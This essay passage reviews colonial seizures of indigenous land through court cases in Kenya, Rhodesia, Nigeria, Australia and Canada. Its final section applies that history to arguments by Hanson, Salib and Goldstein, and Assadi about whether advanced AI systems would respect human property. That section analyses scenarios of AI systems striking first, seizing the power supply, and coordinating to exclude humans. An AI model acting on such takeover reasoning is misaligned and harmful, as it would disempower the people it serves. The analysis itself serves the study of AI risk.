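Parsaloi Ole Gilisho, a leader of the warriors, organized a lawsuit. He and three other plaintiffs asked the protectorate's High Court to return Laikipia and award £5,000 for livestock that had died during the move. They argued that the elders who signed in 1911 had no authority to bind them. Local officials banned Maasai from selling cattle to pay the lawyers. At one point the officials refused to let the lawyers into the reserve or their clients out, although the Colonial Office had told the governor not to obstruct the case.

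The High Court dismissed the case in May 1913, and an appeal court upheld the decision in December. The judges held that the Maasai were "protected foreigners" who kept a vestige of sovereignty, so the agreements were treaties and acts of state, which the protectorate's courts could not enforce. Alexander Morrison, the Maasai's lawyer, answered that Britain now governed the country and ran its courts, so the agreements were ordinary contracts. If they really were acts of state, he added, no court could even remove a squatter from land reserved for the Maasai.

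The Maasai lost their case partly because the judges credited them with some sovereignty. The International Court of Justice later rejected Old Calabar's claim to Bakassi partly because it thought the chiefs there had too little sovereignty.

The Maasai could still have appealed to the Privy Council in London. Hughes (2002), in *Moving the Maasai*, found that the British government had good reason to expect defeat, and officials discussed how much compensation to pay. But the Maasai did not appeal, apparently because they could not raise the money. Maasai elders say instead that somebody threatened to drown Ole Gilisho at sea if he sailed for England, though Hughes could not verify this.

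The officials' worry supports Thompson, since they thought a British court might rule against them. But the Maasai had to get their case to London first, and the local government controlled their movements and the sale of their cattle.

### Southern Rhodesia

Africans did not bring the Southern Rhodesia case. The British South Africa Company, Cecil Rhodes's chartered firm, had defeated the Ndebele king Lobengula in 1893 and governed the country afterwards. In 1914 the settlers' representatives disputed the Company's claim to own all the land it had not yet granted, and the British government referred the question to the Privy Council. Sympathizers in Britain paid for lawyers to argue that the land still belonged to the Africans.

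In July 1918 Lord Sumner delivered the Privy Council's judgment in *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), which placed indigenous peoples on a scale. He said some were "so low in the scale of social organization" that a court could not turn their customs into property rights. Others had legal ideas "hardly less precise than our own", which a court could enforce once it had studied them. He put the Africans of Southern Rhodesia nearer the bottom, but admitted that any account of their former rights was largely guesswork. The war had kept their lawyers from collecting more evidence.

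Sumner reasoned that if the Africans had never had private rights in the land, the Crown could dispose of it after the conquest. If they had, the Crown had ended those rights when it authorized white settlement and native reserves in 1894 and 1898. He accepted the usual presumption that a conqueror respects private property, but held that the settlement of the country overrode it. This is strong evidence for the legitimation view, because the Africans got a hearing but could not have won it with any fact about their landholding.

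The Company lost as well. It relied on an 1891 concession in which Lobengula let Eduard Lippert, a German financier, grant land to settlers in the king's name. Sumner found that the concession gave Lippert no land of his own. He noted that on the Company's reading, the whole people would have depended on this stranger's good nature for their gardens and pastures. The Crown therefore owned the ungranted land. The Spectator (1918), which praised the judgment as "a model of good law and good sense", reported that the Company could still recover its administrative costs from land sales.

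A powerful company had to obey the law, but the Crown benefited, and the judgment gave Africans no rights they could enforce. In 1923 a minister told Parliament that Africans could live on the ungranted land outside the reserves if they paid a small rent (Hansard, 1923).

### Amodu Tijani's claim to compensation

Three years after the Rhodesian decision, an African chief named Amodu Tijani won a case in the same court. He was head of the Oluwa, one of the landowning chiefly families of Lagos. The colonial government had taken some of the community's land at Apapa, on the mainland, for public purposes. The colony's chief justice held that Tijani had only a right to manage the land and collect small rents, and that the government had to pay only for that right. Tijani got special leave to appeal to the court in London.

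In *Amodu Tijani v The Secretary, Southern Provinces* (1921), Lord Haldane, writing for the Privy Council, reversed the lower court and warned judges against forcing African landholding into English categories. The community had a shared right to use the land, which could be so complete that the Crown kept only limited powers of administration. King Docemo's cession of Lagos in 1861 had not ended this right, because courts should presume that a change of sovereign does not affect private property. The government therefore had to pay as if it were acquiring full ownership, except where the land was unoccupied.

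The community still could not refuse to give up the land. Haldane sent the case back to the colony's Supreme Court, and the local Native Council was to divide the compensation, subject to the governor's approval. The colonial government thus had to carry out a judgment against itself, and it paid £22,500.

Haldane did not mention Sumner's scale. Settlement probably explains the difference between the two decisions better than the fact that Britain had gained Lagos by cession and Rhodesia by conquest, though a lawyer could use that fact to reconcile them. Few Europeans wanted to farm around Lagos, so recognizing African title there cost the government some money without threatening white farmers. In Rhodesia, recognizing African title would have cast doubt on the settlers' title to their farms.

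### Treaty terms and total losses

Court cases can show what law allowed, but there are too few of them to show how much it usually restrained governments. The political scientist Arthur Spirling looked for a pattern in the roughly 600 agreements that the United States made with Native nations between 1784 and 1911. He used a computer to measure how similar the documents' language was, then used these measurements and some well-known examples to place the documents on a scale from less to more harsh. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) summarizes his 2012 article on this work, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*.

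Spirling expected that a reform of 1871 might have changed the terms Native nations got, because it ended the president's power to make treaties with them and gave the House of Representatives a larger role. He found little sign that it did. The terms had become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and Native nations weaker. Spirling concludes that when one side is overwhelmingly powerful, particular institutions make little difference to what the weaker side gets.

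This conclusion is broader than his test supports. The reform moved power between branches of the same government, so it cannot show whether an independent court would have helped. *Johnson v. M'Intosh* was also decided in the 1820s, so it is hard to separate the effect of growing American power from that of a weaker legal title. And the method measures the wording of agreements, not whether the government kept them. In 1852, for example, the Senate secretly rejected 18 treaties that had promised land to California nations.

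Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, measured how much land Native nations lost in what is now the contiguous United States. They combined treaties, court records, government maps and Native nations' own records, then compared each nation's earliest documented territory with its present one. They calculated the loss in two ways:

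- **Plain area.** Native nations had a documented presence in about 7 million square kilometres, and have recognized land in about 427,000 today. This is a loss of 93.9 percent.
- **Overlapping territories.** If three nations used the same 1,000 square kilometres, this method counts 3,000. By this measure, the loss was 98.9 percent.

About 42 percent of the nations in the data have no recognized land today. The rest hold, on average, 2.6 percent of their former area. Their present land is also hotter and drier on average than their former land and less likely to lie over oil and gas, though it is lower and less rugged, which may make it easier to farm.

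The percentages are approximate. The researchers mapped historical territory by county, so a nation that used one valley could count as present in the whole county. They mapped present-day land much more finely, which exaggerates the loss. Other errors understate it, because gaps in the records probably hide some historical territory, and the present-day figure includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma where Native nations do not own most of the land. These errors are unlikely to change the conclusion that the loss was nearly total. But the study does not separate land that nations sold from land that the government seized, so it cannot show how much difference the law made.

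### Whether recognized owners kept more land

If law restrained dispossession, people whose title it recognized should have kept more land. A simple comparison does not show this:

| Place | Indigenous title in colonial law | Land left to indigenous people | Settlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | Recognized as a right of occupancy | About 6 percent today | Large majority |
| New Zealand | Recognized, then converted into saleable shares | About 11 percent by 1911 | Large majority |
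| Southern Rhodesia | Not recognized | About 30 percent set aside for Africans in 1930 | About 1 for every 20 Africans |
| Southern Nigeria | Recognized as communal | Most farmland | Very few |

Africans in Southern Rhodesia had no recognized title to the country as a whole, yet the government set aside a larger share of the land for them than Native Americans or Māori kept of theirs. This was probably because there were so few settlers. Where Europeans arrived in large numbers and epidemics had killed many of the inhabitants, the survivors lost huge amounts of land even when their title was recognized.

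The figures also cover different kinds of holding. Most of the Rhodesian land was in reserves that the government controlled, often on poor soil, while Māori owned their land and could sell it. Governments were also more likely to recognize title where the inhabitants could fight or where few settlers wanted to farm, and both conditions would have helped people keep land even without legal recognition.

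The law's effect on payment is clearer. The Oluwa received the full value of occupied land because the Privy Council recognized their title, while the Tee-Hit-Ton received nothing for their timber because the US Supreme Court did not recognize theirs. Legal rights could also delay a taking. *Worcester* upheld Cherokee rights against Georgia, but the federal government still removed the Cherokee. On this evidence, law restrained the terms on which land was taken more than the amount taken.

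### How settlers' own titles stayed secure

Colonial law reassured settlers who might have feared for their own land when a government cancelled their neighbours' rights, partly by tying the loss of rights to a status settlers did not have. In 1890 a British naval captain seized James Baird's lobster factory in Newfoundland to carry out an agreement with France. When Baird sued, the captain pleaded act of state. The Privy Council rejected the plea in *Walker v. Baird* (1892) because Baird was a British subject on British territory. The same defence succeeded against the Maasai in 1913 because they were protected foreigners. The indigénat likewise applied to French subjects but not to citizens.

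Governments also controlled who could grant land. A British proclamation of June 1891 made European landholdings in Mashonaland, the eastern part of what became Southern Rhodesia, invalid until the High Commissioner approved them. Courts could not recognize a grant from an African chief unless the Secretary of State approved it. After the conquest, the Company opened a deeds registry in May 1894. When people questioned the validity of its survey rules, new regulations the next year declared everything done under those rules lawful. A settler who bought a registered farm did not have to fear a rival with a deed from Lobengula. The approval requirements hurt Europeans who had bought from indigenous sellers, as similar rules had hurt Batman and Johnson's heirs elsewhere.

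Finally, judges examined every transfer after the government's first grant, but not how the government had got the land. Sumner wrote that no subject could challenge Queen Victoria's policy after the conquest, yet he called the Company's grants to settlers "unquestionably valid". He also would not treat the remaining land as ownerless, because the system of landholding depended on registered grants.

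The courts and the army protected settlers' land much better than they protected indigenous land from settlers. In the 1780s, fearing war, the United States sent troops under Josiah Harmar to evict Americans from land that treaties guaranteed to Native nations. But settlers kept coming, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*.

Europeans could lose property under their own law too. Thompson's foresters were English subjects, with the same king and courts as the landowners who opposed them. But they held shared rights to graze animals and cut turf, and lawyers increasingly thought of property as owned absolutely by one person. The landowners who gained from enclosure also controlled Parliament, and as it enclosed common land, it gave those rights to individual owners and paid the commoners little or nothing.

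## What courts and institutions have repudiated, and what they kept

Since 1975, courts, the United Nations and the Vatican have rejected much of the reasoning that colonial governments used to claim land, but they have mostly left the resulting land titles in place.

### Western Sahara

Spain proclaimed a protectorate over part of the Saharan coast in 1884. As it prepared to leave in the 1970s, Morocco and Mauritania both claimed the territory, and the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had been terra nullius when Spain colonized it. In *Western Sahara* (1975), the Court unanimously answered that it had not. The inhabitants were nomads, but they were organized in tribes under chiefs who could represent them. The Court found that, whatever jurists had written, states of that period had not treated the land of organized peoples as ownerless. States had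 acquired such land through agreements with local rulers, and Spain itself had relied on papers that the chiefs had signed.

The opinion rejected occupation as a title to inhabited land but gave more weight to treaties with local rulers, calling them "derivative roots of title". The Court declined to decide whether Spain's treaties were lawful, because the General Assembly had not asked. A colonial power could therefore lose the argument that a country had been empty and still rely on a treaty form its agent had filled in. In 2002 the Court upheld Britain's dealings with Bakassi partly on this basis.

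The International Court of Justice also found that neither Morocco nor Mauritania had held sovereignty over the territory, though some tribes there had owed allegiance to the Moroccan sultan. The court concluded that these ties did not affect the right of the territory's people to choose their own future. Three weeks later Morocco sent about 350,000 civilians across the border. Spain left in 1976, and Morocco now controls most of the territory. The vote on independence that Spain promised its people has never been held.

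### What Mabo rejected

Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people sued Queensland in 1982 over land in the Murray Islands. Three years later, Queensland's parliament tried to end the case by declaring that any rights that had survived the 1879 annexation were extinguished without compensation. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Australia* (1992) reports that the High Court struck down this law because it conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act of 1975. The court gave its main judgment on 3 June 1992, a few months after Mabo died.

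Six of the seven judges held that native title had survived British sovereignty. To reach this result, Justice Brennan had to explain when a court may abandon a rule that property owners have relied on for a century and a half. He asked whether the rule seriously offended modern values of justice, and whether the damage from overturning it would be out of proportion to the benefit. He said courts could not "fracture the skeleton of principle" that held the law together. He found that the Crown's automatic ownership of all colonial land seriously offended those values, and that the legal system could do without it.

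The old rule also had absurd results. A Queensland statute banned occupying Crown land without a licence, and the state's lawyer conceded that if it applied to the Meriam, the government could lawfully have driven them into the sea.

### What Mabo kept

The judges would not question British sovereignty, and they confirmed that a sovereign can end rights to land. In the majority's view, when the Crown granted a freehold or an ordinary lease, it extinguished native title there, even if the governor who signed the grant had not considered the inhabitants. Brennan wrote that Aboriginal people had lost their land "parcel by parcel" through such grants, not all at once in 1788. This reasoning held governments responsible for the dispossession but also made it legally effective. Native title could survive only where the Crown had granted or used little land, so the peoples whose land settlers had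 most wanted could claim the least.

Native title was also weaker than a settler's title. The High Court of Australia presumes that a statute does not allow the Crown to take back land it has granted. Brennan found no such presumption for native title, because the Crown had never granted it, but he required a "clear and plain intention" to extinguish it. Native title holders could surrender their land to the Crown but could not sell it to outsiders, so the Crown remained the only buyer. If a group stopped observing its laws and customs, and so lost its connection with the land, it lost its title too. A government that had driven people off their country could therefore defeat their descendants' claim.

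The judges split four to three over compensation. Justices Deane, Toohey and Gaudron thought that if the Crown had extinguished native title by an inconsistent grant, without clear statutory authority, it had acted wrongfully and owed damages. Brennan, Chief Justice Mason and Justice McHugh disagreed. Justice Dawson, the only judge who rejected the Meriam claim, cast the deciding vote against letting other peoples claim payment for what they had lost. He thought that Aboriginal people had only ever occupied land with the Crown's permission.

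Simpson, in *Mabo, International Law, Terra Nullius and the Stories of Settlement*, objects that the judgment is incoherent. If Australia was not terra nullius, Britain could not have acquired it by occupation, and the Court should have asked whether Britain had conquered it or received it by treaty. Instead, Simpson argues, the judges invented a category, "the occupation of already occupied territory". The objection is logically sound, but a finding of conquest would not have returned any farms, since a conqueror can also grant land away. It would mainly have helped Aboriginal people argue, under Blackstone's rule for conquered countries, that their laws had stayed in force after 1788.

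### The Native Title Act

*Mabo* alarmed miners and farmers whose titles dated from after 1975. The Racial Discrimination Act of that year had barred governments from treating native title worse than other property, so some of these grants might be invalid. The Native Title Act of 1993 allowed governments to validate them and, in return, gave native title holders a right to compensation. As MoAD notes, the Act also set up a process for claiming land that the Crown had never granted away. It gave native title holders and claimants a right to negotiate over new mines, but not to veto them.

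Claimants must prove that their community has kept up its traditional laws and customs since Britain acquired sovereignty. In 2002 the High Court held that this observance must have been substantially uninterrupted, and ruled against the Yorta Yorta, whose country on the Murray River settlers had occupied early. *Native Title in the Twenty-First Century* (Brennan, 2026) describes this period as one of judicial retrenchment.

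Native title claims can still fail for lack of proof of a continuing connection to the land. In August 2026 a judge rejected a Gunditjmara claim to part of the Victorian coast on that ground, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court rejects Gunditjmara native title claim over Victorian coastal area* (2026). The same month the Western Yalanji were due to win recognition of native title over 170,827 hectares of Cape York, in the remote north, according to Torre's *Western Yalanji determination brings Cape York native title 'to the finish line'* (2026).

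By the early 2020s courts had recognized native title over some 40 percent of Australia, although the original case concerned only nine square kilometres. Across most of the land under native title, the title is non-exclusive, so its holders may hunt, camp or hold ceremonies there but cannot keep a cattle company out.

### What a lost title is worth

The Yolngu of the Gove Peninsula, who lost *Milirrpum* in 1971, later returned to court over the same land. Galarrwuy Yunupingu, who had interpreted for his elders in the first case, claimed compensation for the Gumatj clan because the federal government had granted interests in the clan's land, or taken the land for itself, between 1939 and 1969. Australia's constitution requires the federal government to pay "just terms" when it acquires property. The government argued that the Crown could always end native title at will, so ending it had taken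 nothing from anyone.

In *Commonwealth of Australia v Yunupingu* (2025), the High Court of Australia rejected this argument, though the US Supreme Court had accepted much the same argument from the US government in *Tee-Hit-Ton*. A majority of the High Court held that native title ends because a government acts to end it, not because of a weakness in the title. Fellows and Mills, in *‘Just terms’, native title and the territories*, explain that the judges also overruled a 1969 decision that had exempted the territories from the just-terms rule.

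But the ruling leaves out most of the country, because the constitution's promise of just terms binds the federal government and not the states. The states carried out most of the extinguishment of native title before 1975, according to Allens' *High Court rules on Commonwealth liability for native title acquisitions* (2025). A clan in the Northern Territory may therefore recover money for a lease of 1939, while the Kulin cannot use this ruling to recover anything for Melbourne. Yunupingu died in 2023, and the High Court sent his clan's claim back to a lower court to decide whether the government owed them a payment.

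A case from Western Australia shows how courts set compensation. The Yindjibarndi claimed native title in 2003 and won it in 2017. In the meantime, the state granted the Fortescue group mining rights over 563 square kilometres of the area, and in 2012 Fortescue opened a large iron ore mine there without the Yindjibarndi corporation's agreement. The company's own documents indicate that the mine has completely destroyed 124 heritage sites. The Yindjibarndi asked for more than A$800 million for economic loss, based on a share of the mine's earnings, and A$1 billion for cultural loss, the damage to their spiritual connection with the land.

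In May 2026 Justice Stephen Burley awarded about A$100,000 for economic loss and A$150 million for cultural loss, according to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026). He valued the land as freehold suited mostly to grazing, which comes to less than A$200 a square kilometre. This low valuation is less unfair than it looks, because Australian farmers do not usually own the ore under their land either. But a landowner who can refuse a mine may be able to negotiate a share of its profits, and the court's valuation included nothing for that bargaining power. The Yindjibarndi argued that other mining companies in the region paid traditional owners about half a percent.

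For cultural loss, Burley considered two earlier compensation awards but did not treat the comparison as decisive. One was A$1.3 million for 1.27 square kilometres at Timber Creek in the Northern Territory. At that rate the Yindjibarndi would have received about A$576 million, which he thought excessive. Torre (2026) reports in *Federal Court issues orders in landmark native title compensation case* that the formal orders came to about A$150.3 million. The Yindjibarndi, the state and Fortescue have all appealed, according to McNamara (2026) in *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court’s native title compensation ruling*.

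### Canada

Britain and Canada bought land by treaty across much of the country, but British Columbia made treaties for only a small part of its territory and denied for more than a century that there was any Aboriginal title to buy. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en chiefs claimed about 58,000 square kilometres. The trial judge had given little weight to their oral histories. The Supreme Court of Canada held that courts must take such evidence seriously, and that Aboriginal title is a right to the land itself, not just a right to hunt or fish on it. It also held that governments could override the title for purposes such as farming, logging, mining and settlement if they could justify it, and that they would usually have to pay compensation. The Court ordered a new trial, which never took place, so the chiefs gained no land from the case.

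In 2014, the Tsilhqot'in became the first nation to win a declaration of Aboriginal title, to about 1,750 square kilometres of British Columbia's interior. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that terra nullius "never applied in Canada", as the Royal Proclamation of 1763 confirmed. *The Canadian Legal Genealogy of Terra Nullius* (Pike, 2022) contrasts her statement with a training course for British Columbia's lawyers, which teaches that colonizers treated Canada as nobody's land. McLachlin is right about the Proclamation and the treaties, but the course describes British Columbia's conduct better. McLachlin also held that the Crown gained underlying title to all the land in the province when it asserted sovereignty, but she did not explain how it could do so without a treaty, a conquest or an empty country. For this reason, the Anishinaabe legal scholar John Borrows argued that terra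 nullius had survived the judgment.

Unlike the Tsilhqot'in, the Cowichan included privately owned land in their claim. Their ancestors had a fishing village on the Fraser River, in what is now the city of Richmond, and the Crown had sold most of the site to settlers. Gowling WLG's *Aboriginal title in Metro Vancouver* reports that the trial lasted 513 days and was probably the longest in Canadian history. In *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*, decided in August 2025, Justice Barbara Young found Aboriginal title to about 732 acres and declared the federal government's and the city's titles there "defective and invalid". According to OKT Law's *The Historic Cowichan Decision* (2025), this was the first time a Canadian court declared Aboriginal title to land held in fee simple, the usual form of private ownership.

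Under *Mabo*, the old Crown grants would have ended the Cowichan's title. Young held instead that the title still existed and that the grants had unjustifiably infringed it. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel anyone's private title (Powless, 2026, *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*), but owners wanted to know what their deeds were worth if someone else also had title. Montrose Properties, which owns about 120 hectares of warehouses and other industrial land there, asked to reopen the trial. In June 2026 Young refused, calling the attempt an "abuse of process". A First Nation chief said the company had waited too long (Gupta, 2026, *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long to challenge Cowichan title*). Delay counted against a landowner here, as it had against the Oneida in the US Supreme Court's *Sherrill* decision.

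British Columbia is appealing the Cowichan Tribes decision. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, warned in Voice Online's *Province to appeal Cowichan Tribes court decision* of unintended consequences for private property. Lord Glenelg had the same worry in 1836. In December 2025, New Brunswick's Court of Appeal took the opposite view from Young, holding that the Wolastoqey could seek compensation from the Crown but not a declaration of title over private land. The Supreme Court of Canada will probably have to choose between the two views.

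Negotiation has transferred more land than these trials have. In 2024 British Columbia recognized the Haida Nation's title to all of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago of about 10,000 square kilometres, and the Haida agreed that existing private titles there would continue.

### The United Nations and the Vatican

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in September 2007, after more than twenty years of drafting. The only votes against it came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, four countries built on land that settlers took, though all four later endorsed it. Article 26 recognizes indigenous peoples' right to land they have traditionally owned or used. Article 28 calls for the return of land taken without their free, prior and informed consent, or for fair compensation where return is impossible. But the Declaration is not a binding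 treaty, and Article 46 protects the territorial integrity of existing states. In 2021 Canada passed a law to implement the Declaration. Its preamble condemns the doctrines of discovery and terra nullius by name but does not transfer any land.

Catholic institutions had been under pressure for decades to disown the fifteenth-century bulls. Protesters raised the subject at a papal Mass in Quebec in July 2022 (Catholic News Service, *Responding to Indigenous, Vatican disavows 'doctrine of discovery'*). In March 2023 two Vatican departments issued the *Joint Statement on the “Doctrine of Discovery”*. It repudiates "those concepts that fail to recognize the inherent human rights of indigenous peoples", including the doctrine, and acknowledges that they suffered from the taking of their lands (Vatican News, *Vatican formally repudiates doctrine of discovery*, 2023). The statement blames colonial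 powers for misusing the bulls and denies that the doctrine was ever Catholic teaching.

Critics replied that the statement neither formally revoked the bulls nor gave back any land. Revoking them would have changed little in court, because Marshall had not based American title on papal grants and a pope's decision would not bind later justices. The complaint about land is stronger, since Catholic bodies still own property in former colonies. Some have acted on their own, such as the Jesuits in South Dakota who began returning about 500 acres to the Rosebud Sioux in 2017. In November 2025 the Vatican gave back 62 indigenous objects, including a kayak, from its museums.

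### How long the corrections took

| Original act | Correction | Years between | What changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander VI's grant to Castile, 1493 | Vatican statement, 2023 | 530 | No land |
| British sovereignty over what became British Columbia, 1846 | *Tsilhqot'in*, 2014 | 168 | About 1,750 square kilometres |
| Annexation of the Murray Islands, 1879 | *Mabo*, 1992 | 113 | Title to most of nine square kilometres, and a right for others to claim |
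| Spain's protectorate in the Sahara, 1884 | *Western Sahara*, 1975 | 91 | Nothing to the inhabitants |
| Last of the disputed grants at Gove, 1969 | *Yunupingu*, 2025 | 56 | No payment under the judgment itself |

Delay makes a correction cheaper for the state, because land keeps passing to private owners whose titles courts will protect. Those owners deserve protection. A family that bought a house in Melbourne last year took nothing from the Kulin, and evicting them would be a new injustice. But the colonial government sold the land, and its successor could compensate the Kulin without touching anyone's house. The cost of compensation explains more of the reluctance to pay. In *Yunupingu* the federal government warned of "a vast but presently unquantifiable liability", much as the American government had in *Tee-Hit-Ton*.

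In November 2025, 190 years after Bourke voided Batman's deeds, the state of Victoria signed what it called Australia's first treaty with Aboriginal people. The treaty gave them a permanent elected body to advise the government but returned no land.

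## Whether AI systems would gain by taking human property

Colonial governments took land from indigenous peoples while their own citizens continued to trust their title deeds. Several writers on AI nevertheless expect powerful AI systems to respect human property, even if those systems don't care about humans. They argue that AI systems that own things and trade would lose more than they gained by taking from humans.

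### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether future robots keep the law than about what the robots want. He compared this to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree with few skills to sell doesn't need the locals to share her tastes, but she does need them to leave her savings alone. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably on their savings among far more capable machines, provided the machines kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he adds that people have long used trade, contracts and treaties to live with strangers. He thinks the fear that the rich will outbid everyone else remains even in peacetime.

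*How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?* replies that machines that wanted what we want would be far better for us than machines that merely traded with us. That is true if people can build such machines, but Hanson's proposal matters most if they cannot.

Supporters of Hanson's view also compare humans to pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to support old people, mostly strangers, because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. AI-run firms might accept a similar cost. At first, humans will own the factories, power contracts and computers these firms need, and a firm that leases them lawfully will outgrow one that tries to build everything itself. But American pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old, so those workers have reasons to pay that AI systems may lack.

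### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn the argument into a game. AI systems are now their makers' property. A company may delete a system whose goals differ from its own, and the police and courts would back the company. A capable system that expects this has a reason to strike first, and humans who expect it to strike have the same reason. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or leave the other alone:

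| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans leave AI systems alone** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each in peace. A contract not to fight would not help, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case.

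Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. An AI system might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking, and it can keep trading. War is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help prevent war by showing AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

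The numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves out discounting, the lower value that people place on later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking yields more. In their example, trading yields more only if the discount stays below 0.06 percent a trade. Parties that trade many times a day could easily meet this condition, but an AI system that expected to need humans for only a few more years might not.

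The model also works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that they could, even once AI systems are better at every task. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 and using that time to earn $500. An AI system that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its chips for more valuable work. But people need energy to live, and a system that was short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would not protect humans who had nothing to offer.

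Germany began shutting the Duala of Cameroon out of their trade as middlemen, and less than twenty years later it began clearing them off their land.

### If humans have nothing to sell

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that humans could be safe as pure rentiers, people who live on what they own. His argument does not depend on human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

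His example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even the winners would find less to buy. He cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by about 80 percent after the Bolsheviks took over most factories and land. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures caused only part of this collapse. The Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner in the country, whereas colonial governments mostly took from people outside the settlers' own community.

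Assadi wants AI systems with lasting goals to earn wages and own property, so that they too would lose by undermining property rights. He adds that companies would then have a commercial reason to build systems that willingly paid back their training costs. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, objected that a company able to build such systems could presumably also make them leave humans alone, in which case property rights would add little. Assadi answered that the first systems may be easy to align with human wishes but later ones may drift from those wishes, and that property rights would then protect humans.

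### Whether humans could be cut out alone

Filan's main objection was that AI systems could choose whose property to take based on whether the owner was useful. They would take from humans, who produced nothing, and spare every AI system that still did useful work.

Assadi replied that systems that are useful now will become obsolete. Suppose weak, middling and strong AI systems all work for pay. The weak ones know that newer models will replace them, and that they will then live off their savings as humans do. A rule that allowed robbing the useless would threaten them too. The strongest systems might never expect to become obsolete, but they would still employ weaker ones, which might strike or demand higher wages after seeing humans robbed. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could instead seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which no human conqueror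 can do. Assadi thought the weaker systems could threaten to destroy the computers before they were seized.

Filan also raised a case in which the fear of being next does not seem to restrain people. Those who study AI risk expect machines far more capable than humans, so they would benefit from a norm against the strong killing the weak. Yet as far as he knows, most of them eat meat. Assadi answered that animals do not keep such a norm, so eating them breaks no agreement. This reply weakens Assadi's own argument, because AI systems could likewise decide that humans were outside the agreement.

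AI systems might not need a test of usefulness to take human property, since it is usually easy to tell an AI system from a human. A strong enough group can rewrite property rules in its own favour if a clear marker separates its members from its victims, because the members then know that they are safe. American slavery lasted for more than two centuries alongside strong protection for white people's property. Colonial law used such markers too, tying the loss of rights to a status that settlers did not have.

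Assadi doubts that future conflicts would set all AI systems against all humans. He expects mixed alliances, like those in many past conflicts. But an alliance does not always protect the weaker ally afterwards. Māori chiefs in Hawke's Bay, for example, fought on the colonial government's side and still lost their land.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems could coordinate with one another without including humans, and might even merge or build a joint successor. Assadi answers that negotiations fail even between rational parties, because each side hides what it knows and cannot guarantee its future conduct. He is probably right that AI systems would not coordinate perfectly, but rivals can agree to exclude others without trusting each other much. The European powers agreed on rules for claiming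 African coasts at Berlin in 1885, though they were at war with one another in 1914.

### Princes, the Cherokee and Tasmania

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often conquerors take everything. He points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and that the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left.

The record of British India partly supports him. Britain annexed several princely states between 1848 and 1856, including Satara, Jhansi and Awadh, and this helped to cause the rebellion of 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the remaining princes' treaties and seek no more territory. At independence more than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of India. This is good evidence that taking from some owners can alarm others enough to make the taker stop. But the princes also governed millions of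 people at little cost to Britain, and several had helped to put down the rebellion. Assadi's human rentiers would have no comparable service to offer.

Assadi accepts that the United States took far more from Native Americans, but doubts that doing so served its interests. In his account, Thomas Jefferson planned to teach Native nations modern farming so that they could live on less land and give up the rest. The plan was working among the Cherokee until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racism and partly because the government could not keep settlers off Cherokee land. This gave other nations good reason to distrust American promises, and their distrust made later wars worse.

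This account is too favorable to Jefferson, whose administration had promised Georgia that it would end all Native title in the state, and it leaves out that the Cherokee took up farming but then refused to sell more land. Assadi is right that removal was expensive. The war against the Seminole who resisted it lasted from 1835 to 1842 and killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But other Native nations went on signing treaties, often because they had little choice, and the Georgians who won Cherokee farms in the state lottery had no reason to think their own titles were in danger.

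Assadi also told Filan that Jefferson's plan, which he described as a "semi-coerced sale", was economically rational, though he did not call it just. His argument is therefore mainly against taking everything at once. Native nations lost nearly all their land anyway, much of it through one pressured sale after another.

Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which colonizers gained by taking everything. He explains it by an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The claim about negotiation conflicts with the historical record, since George Augustus Robinson persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The British could have bargained with the Tasmanians but were strong enough not to need to.

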